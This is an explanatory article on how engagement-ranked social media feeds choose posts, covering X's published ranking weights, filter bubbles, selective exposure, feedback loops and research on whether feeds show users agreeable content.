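# Engagement-optimised social media feeds: why they show people agreeable content, who profits, and what they do to users

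## What an engagement-optimised feed is and what it means for one to flatter

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social media app shows a user. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), software called a ranking algorithm chooses which posts appear and in what order. It chooses mainly by predicting engagement, meaning measurable actions such as watching, liking, sharing, replying and returning to the app. It puts posts the user will probably watch or answer near the top, and moves those the user will probably ignore near the bottom or leaves them out. The apps are free and earn their money from advertising, so the companies have a reason to keep people scrolling.

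Critics have argued for well over a decade that such feeds flatter their users, showing them what they already believe and enjoy.

### From friends' posts to recommended videos

Facebook opened in 2004 without a feed. Users visited one another's profile pages, and the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, recalled in Fortune (2016) that there was "no guarantee" anyone would see what a person put there. Facebook launched News Feed on 5 September 2006. The launch note, which Nieman Lab reproduces, described a personalised list of stories about a user's social circles that updated through the day.

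According to a timeline in HuffPost, Facebook switched to real-time, chronological updates in March 2009, with the rise of Twitter in mind. That October it made an algorithmic stream of popular or engaging posts the default, and some users protested, asking for the old order back. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and researchers still use it as the standard comparison.

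*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes three basic designs, which real platforms mix. In a subscription design, users see only posts by the accounts they follow. A network design adds a reshare button, which neither Facebook nor Twitter had at first, so a post can pass from follower to follower and reach people who have never heard of its author. In a purely algorithmic design, users see whatever the system predicts they will engage with, regardless of which accounts they follow.

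Twitter ran almost entirely as a network until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Instagram began ranking because users could not keep up with their feeds. The company reported that by 2016 they were missing 70% of the posts. At that stage, ranking mostly reordered posts that users had, in effect, asked for.

Friends' posts now take up a small share of the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta, which owns both, for monopolising social networking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) went in Meta's favour, on the ground that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube. The judge found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends, and only 7% of their time on Instagram. Short videos from strangers have taken over much of the rest. Meta calls posts from accounts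 that a user has neither friended nor followed "unconnected content", and its own short videos, Reels, are all unconnected. Low figures for friends' content helped Meta's defence, and the exact figures depend on what is counted. Original posts by friends make up fewer than 15% of the posts in Facebook's main feed, while another Meta tally puts friends' posts at 25%, possibly because it includes reshares. But the decline is hard to doubt, since the share of time on Instagram that went to friends' content fell by more than a third between early 2023 and early 2025.

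Several changes pushed feeds away from friends' posts and towards recommended videos. Smartphone ownership in the US rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and people began keeping up with friends in group chats. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and AI systems became good at finding, among millions of clips, the few that would keep a given person watching. Meanwhile, users' friend lists had filled up with acquaintances, and friends were posting less in public, so Meta was running short of friends' posts to show. TikTok, which reached the US in 2018, didn't need friends' posts. People spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok on its For You page, which the algorithm assembles from users' behaviour. In response, Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

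A feed limited to a user's friends can only show what those friends post, including opinions the user can't stand. When the system can choose from any public video, it has far more room to fit the feed to the person, and so to flatter them.

### What people do and what they say they want

A company may want satisfied users, advertising revenue, or even a better-informed public, but those goals are little help in deciding which post to show one person at a given moment. Engagement is more useful for this because the system gets feedback on every post. Narayanan accordingly defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. This is a little narrower than common usage, since companies also track whether people come back the next day. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues,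 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of action, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The platform combines such predictions into a single score and sorts posts by it, a general method the paper calls engagement-based ranking.

Engagement-based ranking relies on the assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) distinguishes these revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want.

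People do not always want more of what they engage with. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. In that case, refilling the bowl makes things worse, even though the host means to be kind. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform that infers what users want from their behaviour will make the same mistake, even if it cares only about their happiness. If they are right, people can regret time spent on a feed even when the platform is not greedy, although greed may well add to the problem.

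The judge in the Meta case read the same kind of gap the other way. In a passage that Pixel Envy quotes in *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*, he writes that "whatever users might say they desire", unconnected videos are what draws them in, and that Meta is giving its customers what they want. He infers what people want from what they watch, and he may be correct, since people sometimes do just like what they consume. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of what is good for someone, because people may give a researcher the respectable answer and ask for more foreign news than they would ever read. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by having participants build a feed for a fictional person instead of for themselves.

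### Three ways a feed could flatter

In ordinary speech, flattering people means pleasing them with a favourable picture of themselves, usually to get something. A feed could have the same effect, without intending to, in at least three ways.

A feed could flatter users by showing them posts that match their beliefs. Someone who thinks rent control works would see post after post in favour of it. Posts that attack the other side can also flatter users, because they may make users angry but still leave them feeling that they picked the right side.

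A feed could flatter users by matching their tastes and self-image. A woman who thinks of herself as a serious runner, for example, would see race footage, training plans and shoe reviews. These posts don't involve any disputed belief, and a well-informed friend might have recommended them. This sense of flattery is the hardest to tell apart from usefulness, so a critic who relies on it has to explain what is wrong with showing her these posts.

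A feed could also deliver approval from other people, in the form of likes, admiring comments and new followers. The ranking algorithm affects how much approval users receive, because it determines how many people see their posts.

Agreeable content means posts that fit a reader's beliefs, tastes or self-image. Approval needs separate treatment because it rewards people for what they post and has little to do with what they read. A feed could provide one kind of flattery without the other. For example, a user with three followers may see videos closely tailored to their tastes but get no approval for their own posts.

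Nobody programs a ranking algorithm to do any of this. According to Narayanan, the algorithms mostly just look for patterns in behavioural data. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but he says their expertise goes into the design of the apps' interfaces. He illustrates the result with online adverts that show earwax or toenail fungus. Almost no one clicks on adverts, so if even 0.1% of people click on a disgusting one out of curiosity, the ad system counts it as a success, and the data doesn't record the people who were repelled.

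Any flattery in a feed must therefore come from what the system learns to predict. A system that ranks posts by engagement will show people pleasing posts if they engage more with those, but would show them posts that contradict them if they engaged more with those instead. Engineers choose which actions to count and how heavily to weight them, so the company has some say in the result even without a plan to flatter users.

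### The filter bubble

Eli Pariser, an American activist who had run the progressive campaign group MoveOn.org, first popularised the claim. In a 2011 TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, he described noticing that his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed. He said Facebook had removed them without asking him, because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. He called the result of such personalisation a filter bubble, "your own personal, unique universe of information that you live in online".

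His book *The Filter Bubble* came out the same year. In an extract from it, which Outlook Business published as *Cause for Concern*, Pariser concedes that people have always favoured media that suited them. He thought the filter bubble was new in three ways. Each person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, so people can mistake its contents for an unbiased view of the world. And nobody chooses to enter it the way they choose to turn on Fox News. He expected the filters to spread because they raised profits.

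Pariser's complaint went beyond politics. In a 2011 interview with The Marginalian about his book *The Filter Bubble*, he called the bubble "a comfortable place" that fills up with whatever a person is most likely to click on, such as sex and gossip, and said that whether people will press Like is a poor guide to what they need to see. In the talk he made a similar point about Netflix queues, saying that everyone wants to be someone who has watched *Rashomon*, but tonight they want to watch *Ace Ventura* for the fourth time.

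Pariser's evidence was thin. He had his own feed and screenshots from friends who had searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 protests, one of whom got nothing about the protests on the first page. The idea still spread, and the claims made for it grew. In *Filter bubble*, a critical review, Bruns (2019) describes a version in which search engines and social media are centrally to blame for polarising whole societies. He argues that scholars and journalists seldom define the term rigorously, and blames this for the contradictory research findings.

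Some researchers have tried to define the filter bubble better. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes Michiels and colleagues, who define a technological filter bubble as a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, along any dimension, that results from the choices of those with a stake in the system. Researchers can measure such a fall, but it isn't quite what worried Pariser. A feed that narrowed from ten hobbies to two would count, even if it never touched on politics. The definition would also leave out a feed that was one-sided from the first day and stayed that way, because its diversity never fell.

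Pariser has also revised the idea. In The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), he said he had put too much weight on content and too little on relationships. He had also assumed that a liberal who saw more of Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservatives. He now thought such a person tends to see the most inflammatory clip and has every prejudice confirmed. If so, a feed can flatter its users even when it shows them plenty from the other side.

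The claim that feeds flatter their users raises three questions. Do real feeds favour what their users already believe and enjoy? If so, who gains, and how does this affect users?

### How to read an experiment on a feed

Comparing heavy and light users of an app reveals little about its effects, because the heavy users may have been lonelier or more partisan to begin with. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by letting chance decide which users get a different feed and which keep the usual one. If the groups are large, they start out alike on average, even in ways no one thought to measure. Any later difference must then come from the feed or from luck, and statistical tests indicate how far luck could account for it. Platforms routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, often to see whether a change makes more people open the app on a given day.

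Researchers favour comparing an engagement-optimised feed with a chronological one because this holds constant whom a user follows. If a man follows forty angry commentators, he will see angry posts in any order, and the algorithm is responsible only for any anger beyond what his chronological feed contains. Even then, as Milli and colleagues point out, he might prefer the angriest posts but have had no way to ask for them. They therefore had 806 Twitter users rate the top ten tweets from each of their two feeds, mixed together in random order, and say which they wanted to see. This design measures what each feed contains and how people immediately react to the tweets, but not how using one feed for months would affect them. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, because, as Narayanan observes, newest-first is itself an algorithm and also favours accounts that already have a large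 reach.

A/B tests can't detect some effects, because they rely on one user's behaviour not affecting another's. If ranking leads politicians to write nastier posts, for example, people in both groups will read those posts, and comparing the groups won't reveal the change. Tests can also miss effects that take a long time to appear, since platforms seldom run them for as long as six months.

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose people with a chronological feed rate the opposing party at 30 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and people with a ranked feed rate it at 28. The effect is (28 − 30) / 20, or −0.1 SD, which is small. Assuming that ratings follow a bell curve, if one person were picked at random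 from each group, the person with the ranked feed would rate the party lower about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the feeds made no difference. An effect of half a standard deviation, or 10 points here, would raise that to about 64.

The effect size also depends on how spread out the answers are. If they were closer together, with a standard deviation of 10, the same two-point drop would be 0.2 SD. Every estimate also has a margin of error. If the 95% confidence interval around −0.1 SD runs from −0.25 to 0.05, the data are consistent both with no effect and with one more than twice as large as the estimate. Researchers would report that the experiment found no significant effect, which could mean either that the feed did nothing or that the study had too few people to detect an effect.

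## How a feed scores and orders posts

Most large platforms gather a pool of candidate posts before they score and sort them by engagement. They also filter out posts the user shouldn't see and insert advertisements. Narayanan finds that the similarities between platforms' algorithms far outweigh the differences, so one platform can serve as the main example. X is the obvious choice because, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), no other major social network has published any of its ranking code.

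Twitter first released code in March 2023. In January 2026 the company, now called X, released a new system for its For You feed, which people see by default when they open the app. The system borrows its design from Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X added to the release in May and August.

### Gathering candidates

Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take far too long, so the first step is to select a smaller set. This step can be fast because a slower model ranks the selected posts afterwards. On X, it leaves a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code.

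The candidates come from two main places. X (2026) explains in the documentation for its code that it keeps recent posts in memory and selects those from accounts the user follows. It finds posts from other accounts by searching for similarity to the user. One neural network turns the user, including their history of likes and replies, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A second network does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

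Suppose the lists had only two numbers, the first for running and the second for tax policy. A keen runner's list might be (0.9, 0.2), a marathon video's (0.8, 0.1) and a tax thread's (0.1, 0.9). The video scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the thread scores 0.27, so the video is more likely to enter the pool. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The networks learn them from records of who engaged with what, and nobody decides what each number means.

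The similarity search narrows the feed before ranking begins. If it doesn't retrieve a stranger's post, the ranking model never scores that post, however much the user might have enjoyed it.

### Predicting what the user will do

X runs the candidates through a transformer, a kind of neural network that reads sequences, such as the words in a chatbot conversation. Here the sequence is a user's recent actions, such as likes, replies and shares. The transformer uses it to estimate how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on each candidate post. X's documentation lists fifteen actions. Eleven count in a post's favour, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author and "dwelling", which means pausing on the post. The other four are signs of dislike: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting it. The August code has about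 sixty predictions.

Past behaviour can predict future behaviour because people's tastes overlap. According to Narayanan, most major platforms essentially predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. They judge similarity mostly by behaviour, treating users as similar if they engaged with the same posts and posts as similar if the same users engaged with them.

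A contest Netflix launched in 2006 showed how powerful this approach is. The company released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for better predictions. The best entries used a method called matrix factorisation, which starts with a mostly blank table of users and films and looks for a small set of hidden qualities that would explain the ratings. If some people consistently like one group of films and others like another, one of these qualities might correspond to comedy, even though the films aren't labelled by genre. The method can then predict how someone will rate a film they haven't seen. Netflix had only about 18,000 titles, and the method was too slow for billions of posts, but embeddings use the same patterns.

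A system like this can pick up personal traits that users never disclosed. Some Black Netflix users complained that the company was showing them film thumbnails featuring minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it didn't ask users for their race. Narayanan points out that the complaint and the reply could both be true, since viewing history can act as a proxy for race.

Platforms have plenty of behaviour to learn from. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even so, platforms are poor at predicting whether a user will engage with any single post. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions work much better in aggregate, which is enough to pick out posts that will do well with a large audience,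 or to match niche posts with the people who might want them.

X's model is designed to score each candidate post without comparing it with the others, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the pool. X can therefore save the scores and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes. But the model can't score the feed as a whole. If a user loves one topic, every post about it can score highly, so any variety has to come from a later step.

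### Adding up the score

The system now has a list of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. The usual formula is:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The company sets the weights used to score posts. In April 2023, Twitter's weights included 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, according to PostEverywhere, a seller of social media software that credits the figures to Twitter's own documentation.

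A friend's holiday photo and a stranger's complaint about cyclists might compete for the top of a feed. If the user has a 10% chance of liking the photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. If the user has a 3% chance of liking the complaint and a 4% chance of replying to it, the complaint scores 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.555. The complaint ranks first with three times the score, though the user is less than a third as likely to like it. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one in this formula. These probabilities are high for a real feed, but only their relative sizes affect the order.

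Signs of dislike can lower a post's score. Twitter gave a report a weight of −369. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would report the complaint about cyclists, its score would fall by 0.369, to 0.186, and the two posts would have almost the same score.

X withheld the numerical weights "for security reasons" when it released the new system in January 2026, but published them that August. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, copies the weights from the code.

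| Action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A reply is now worth 10 times as much as a like, down from 27 times. With the new weights, the holiday photo scores 0.10 and the complaint scores 0.215, so the complaint still ranks higher, but by less. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, following its author 4 and visiting the author's profile 0. Among the signs of dislike, muting has a weight of −58.8, "not interested" −43.2 and blocking −31.2.

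The weights are multiplied by the predicted probability that a particular user will like or report a post, not by the number of people who already have. A million existing likes add nothing to a post's score in this formula, although they may have helped train the model. People on X divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. A researcher told Engadget that the 2023 version counted actual likes and shares and that predicting them was new, but according to Narayanan's description, the 2023 formula also multiplied weights by predicted probabilities.

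A large weight also doesn't mean that an action dominates the feed. According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values each action and how rare it is. Suppose a typical post has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.02% chance that the user will copy its link. The like adds 0.01 to the post's score and the copied link adds 0.004, even though copying the link has 40 times the weight. Social Media Today reported that the algorithm is mainly focused on driving shares, but the weights alone can't establish that. Rarity may also explain why blocking someone counts for less than muting them.

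Companies change the weights often. In a shorter piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute about the 2023 release, Narayanan explains that Twitter kept the weights outside its main code for this reason and had already updated the published file once. Such changes may explain why Engadget reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets in 2023, while the April figures put it at 13.5.

### Adjustments, filters and advertisements

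Engineers at X set the weights by hand and have written a series of rules that alter the resulting scores. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, but that is true only of how the model estimates a post's relevance.

One rule limits how often the same author appears. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. Another rule multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. The same discount applies to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows, but not to their original posts. X also occasionally moves a post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth place in the feed, so the system can learn whether people like it. A final step reduces repetition by favouring posts that differ from one another, while still taking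 their scores into account.

Since the summer of 2026, when two people follow each other, X has added 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that X made the change because predicted replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. Bier said that angry replies led the system to show people more of it. He called the change a "15x boost", but it is a fourfold increase. If the holiday photo came from a friend who follows the viewer back, it would score 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25 and beat the stranger's complaint even without the complaint's 0.75 discount. The change does little for a friend's post that nobody would reply to.

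X filters posts both before and after scoring them. Before scoring, it removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Afterwards, it checks for spam, violence and deleted posts. It picks 50 posts but shows only 35, so that it has spares if some fail these checks. Of these checks, 26 apply only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so X can hide a post from other users while still showing it to the author's followers.

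Feeds add advertisements last, and a separate auction decides which ones appear. X classifies the ranked posts by whether advertisers would be happy to appear beside them, and it may move posts so that each advert is next to suitable ones. The order the user sees can therefore differ slightly from the order of the scores. X also puts suggestions of accounts to follow in the sixth slot.

### What X's code leaves out

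John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that X's January release was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency. Researchers could see in outline how the system worked, but X did not release the weights or the trained model, or say what data it had used for training. PPC Land (2026) noted that the advertising code was also missing, though Musk had promised to include it.

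X has since filled several of these gaps. In May it added code for placing adverts and a small trained version of its ranking model, and in August the weights. Outsiders can now run some of the systems themselves, according to Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, in a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X is also giving frequent posters a tool to check whether X has labelled their accounts or posts.

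However, the small model isn't the one that ranks people's feeds, and the training data is still private. Narayanan argued in 2023 that data matters much more than code, because two algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two datasets. The weights show that X favours posts people will probably reply to, but not which posts those are, because the model learned that from users. Researchers still have to look at what a feed contains to find out whether it flatters people.

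### From EdgeRank to watch time

In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with an early formula called EdgeRank, which multiplied two main numbers. One was an affinity score, which estimated how much the user wanted to hear from the person posting, based on things like whether they had interacted recently. The other was a weight for the type of post, which was higher for photos than for plain text, for example. The result fell as the post got older, which kept the feed roughly in date order, though an old post by a close friend could still come out on top. EdgeRank used no machine learning, so engineers chose all of these rules themselves and guessed which types of post people found engaging.

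Facebook soon replaced EdgeRank with machine learning, which could learn that one user prefers photos and another prefers events. In 2018 it introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions". Like Twitter's, this was a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, but Facebook adjusted the sum according to how close the user was to the person posting. Facebook said the aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. The closeness adjustment would have been unnecessary if friends' posts were the most engaging, since the model would have learned to favour them. Narayanan reads it as an attempt to overrule engagement in favour of users' long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm couldn't measure.

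Facebook's scoring formula counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, probably because Facebook wanted to find posts that might go viral and spread them further, and it put comments in the same category as reshares. After finding that the formula was spreading divisive posts, Facebook cut the weight for reshares to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight for comments high. Comments then counted for far more than anything else, and Narayanan suspects that this helped posts that provoke arguments.

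Until 2012 YouTube favoured videos that people were likely to click on, so uploaders learned to use sexualised or misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, which is how long the system predicts someone will watch, counting zero if they don't click. Suppose 10% of people click on a video with a lurid thumbnail but leave after 30 seconds. Its expected watch time is 0.10 × 30 = 3 seconds. If 4% click on a cookery lesson and stay for five minutes, its expected watch time is 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds, so it ranks above the first video despite getting fewer clicks.

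### When watching counts as approval

Watch time became even more important with short video. On TikTok, videos play automatically, and users either watch or swipe to the next one. Either action gives TikTok feedback, so users can rate hundreds of videos without pressing a button. TikTok also uses likes and comments, but its documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal.

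How a platform measures watching affects what videos people make. Long videos can build up more watch time, but short ones are easier to finish. Narayanan observed in 2023 that videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok, even though it had dropped its old length limit, and suggested that this may be because people are more likely to finish them. X gives clips under ten seconds no credit on its main video signal.

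X also counts time spent on ordinary posts. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore whether people paused on a tweet while scrolling, because people pause on trashy posts that they would never choose to share. The 2026 formula adds 0.004 for every second that X expects the user to spend looking at a post. At face value, 12.5 seconds would add 0.05, as much as a 10% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating this as an exact equivalence, since the result depends on how the model scales its predictions.

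A platform that ranks posts by viewing time can easily mistake what holds people's attention for what they want to see, because people don't fully control what catches their eye. Narayanan describes a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder to get a flu jab because the doctor doesn't match their idea of what a doctor looks like, and then lingers on an angry video that they later regret watching.

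Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how long a user will probably look at a post among the significant predictions behind Facebook's recommendations. Users can also press "Show more" or "Show less", which temporarily raises or lowers the scores of that post and others like it. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would also use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and adverts they see. In these conversations, users may state interests that Meta could only guess at from viewing time.

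Platforms can also ask people what they think of their feeds. X's code reserves the twelfth slot for an occasional survey, and YouTube has long run surveys inside its app. But few people answer them. In 2016 YouTube's researchers explained that they trained their model on what people watched, rather than on surveys or thumbs-up ratings, because they had vastly more data on watching.

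## Why learning from behaviour favours agreeable posts

A ranking system that learns from what people watch, click and like will reflect their habits. One well-documented habit is selective exposure, the tendency to choose and trust information that fits one's existing views. The feed's software records each choice and uses it to select the posts the person can choose from next.

### Why people engage with what they agree with

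*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) summarises the psychology behind selective exposure. People look for information that confirms their beliefs. They find contrary information less credible, are less persuaded by it, and remember it less well.

Behaviour on Facebook fits this description. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) cites a finding by Braghieri and colleagues that liberals share left-leaning articles about three times as often as moderate ones and almost never share right-leaning ones. Conservatives do the reverse. The paper also cites data on over 10 million American Facebook users, in which people with strong views shared a disproportionate amount of the political and national news, but not of the stories about sport, entertainment and travel.

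People may prefer agreeable news because it is pleasant, or because it seems more likely to be true. Someone who is confident that a vaccine is safe has some reason to distrust an article that calls it deadly, so they end up with like-minded sources even though they want accuracy. A system that only has their clicks can't distinguish them from someone who chooses agreeable news because it is pleasant.

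Replies often favour posts that users disagree with. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a Fast Company Middle East article by researchers who studied X's feed, explains that people comment more often on posts they take issue with than on posts they agree with. X's formula weights replies much more heavily than likes, so it can promote posts that clash with a user's values. Selective exposure therefore makes a feed more agreeable mainly through clicks, likes and shares, and a company's choice of weights can strengthen or reverse the effect.

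### How one person's habits become a feed

A feed can show users posts they agree with even if it has no record of their opinions. Suppose a new user likes three posts about cycling. The retrieval step places this user near people who liked the same posts. If many of those people also liked posts in favour of a congestion charge, the search will bring up more posts in favour of the charge. Posts against it, which appeal mostly to people with other habits, may never enter the pool. A user who supports the charge therefore gets agreeable posts without having expressed a view. A cyclist who opposes it gets the same posts, at least until the system has more of their own behaviour to learn from.

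The system needs data to correct a wrong guess, and it only gets data on the posts it shows. Suppose the cyclist would click on 8% of posts against the charge, but the system estimates 2% because the cyclist skipped a few while in a hurry. If enough other posts score above 2%, the system stops showing posts against the charge, and the estimate stays at 2%. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, warns that a system can "get stuck in its own assumptions" in this way.

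Researchers call the general problem exposure bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) defines a system as resistant to exposure bias if the pattern of what it showed people in the past has no effect on the ranking it eventually settles on. Systems that aren't resistant tend to recommend popular items too much and neglect small groups with unusual interests. Over time they can also make the recommendations for different groups more alike, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. Missing data preserves whatever lead some posts already have, so it doesn't favour agreeable posts by itself, but selective exposure often gives them that lead.

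### A feedback loop in numbers

To illustrate the loop with invented figures, suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of agreeable and challenging posts. The user clicks on 12% of the agreeable posts and 10% of the challenging ones. The system fills each new round in proportion to the clicks each type received in the previous one.

With 500 posts of each type, the user clicks on 60 agreeable posts and 50 challenging ones, so 60/110, or about 55%, of the next round is agreeable. In that round, agreeable posts get more clicks both because the user is more likely to click on each one and because there are more of them. Each round multiplies the ratio of agreeable to challenging posts by 12/10 = 1.2. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, so about 86% of the feed (6.2/7.2) is agreeable.

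The user's tastes are the same in round ten as at the start. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) makes the general point that recommenders' data can become biased even if nobody's preferences change.

Two simple measures stop the growth. One is exploration, which means deliberately showing some posts the system doesn't expect to do best. Here, a fifth of every round is a random, even mix of the two types, and clicks determine the rest. The other is a diversity rule, which here reserves at least 40% of the feed for challenging posts.

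| Round | Agreeable share, no limits | With one-fifth random | With 40% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| 3 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| 5 | 71% | 62% | 60% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% | 60% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% | 60% |

The diversity rule reduces clicks only slightly in this example. In round ten, the user clicks on 11.2% of posts in the feed with the rule, compared with 11.7% in the feed without limits.

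The feed grows more agreeable each round because the system counts clicks without allowing for how often it showed each type of post. If it divided clicks by showings, it would get 12% and 10% in every round, and a feed that showed posts in proportion to those rates would stay at 55% agreeable. But real feeds sort posts by score. If every agreeable post scored 12 and every challenging one 10, sorting would put all the agreeable posts on top in the first round, even without the loop. Real feeds are less one-sided than that because posts of each type vary a lot, so a funny post from the other side can outrank a dull one from the user's own, and because people get tired of repetition.

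Exploration and diversity rules also solve different problems. Exploration would reveal that the cyclist clicks on 8% of posts against the congestion charge. It does much less for a user who really prefers agreeable posts, because the extra data will confirm that preference. A diversity rule overrides the preference, so someone at the company has to decide that users should see posts they are less likely to click on.

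Companies have a commercial reason to explore. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes live experiments on a large short-video platform, where exploration increased the number of videos in use, which led to more engagement in the long run. But a platform can get that benefit without showing anyone an opposing view, for example by trying out unknown cookery videos on people who like cookery.

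### Position in the feed

The order of a feed affects what people engage with, even when the posts are the same. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested this with 585 Reddit users in the United States. They showed participants screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, each with ten posts, and gave them two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different positions.

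Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place reduced the odds that participants would pick it by about 40%. If 25 in 100 people would pick a post at the top, about 17 in 100 would pick it lower down. Participants seldom said that position had influenced them, and they didn't rate the higher posts as more relevant, more trustworthy or better made. Being at the top seems to have drawn attention to posts without changing what participants thought of them.

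Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, found a bigger gap on a working feed. Paper Skygest runs on the social network Bluesky and shows posts about research from accounts the user follows, newest first. Users were four times as likely to like the post at the top as one that had never been higher than fifth. Since the feed is in date order, this can't be because an algorithm put the most appealing posts first. Greenwood and Garg acknowledge that timing could partly explain the gap, because people may open the feed to like something a friend has just posted. They also cite clearer evidence from an email that lists new economics papers in an effectively random order. The paper at the top gets 33% more views and 27% more citations.

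Position can make a slight preference look like a strong one. Suppose the odds of a click are 1.2 times as high for an agreeable post as for a challenging one in the same position. If the agreeable post is at the top and the challenging one is in the bottom half, the 40% penalty raises the odds ratio in the data to 1.2/0.6 = 2. A system that ignored position would greatly overestimate how much the user prefers agreeable posts. Engineers can partly correct for this with models that compare what a person chose with the alternatives on offer at the time.

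### Newspapers that please their readers

Economists were studying media that please their audiences before ranked feeds existed. Mullainathan and Shleifer published their model of newspapers a year before Facebook launched News Feed. A newspaper in the model receives some data, such as an economic statistic, and can slant its report of them. Readers dislike slant, because it takes effort to work out what really happened, but they also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs:

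satisfaction = u − a × slant² − b × (report − belief)² − price

Here u is the basic value of reading a paper, and a and b measure how strong the two dislikes are. Suppose the economy grew by 1% and readers believe it grew by 3%. If a and b are equal, readers are happiest with a report that makes growth look like 2%. In general, the ideal slant closes b/(a + b) of the gap between the data and the belief. If b is zero, readers only want information and the newspaper doesn't slant.

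A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two reports of a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One warns of a recession, leaves out the starting figure and shows a queue for unemployment benefits. The other calls the increase small, leaves out the level and quotes an investment strategist who thinks it is a good time to buy shares.

Competition doesn't eliminate slant in this model. If all readers hold the same belief, two rival newspapers slant their reports towards it just as a monopolist would, and only the price falls. If readers disagree, the newspapers divide the market between them and slant towards opposite extremes. A conscientious person could still get an accurate picture by reading both, because the slants tend to cancel out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than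 competition does.

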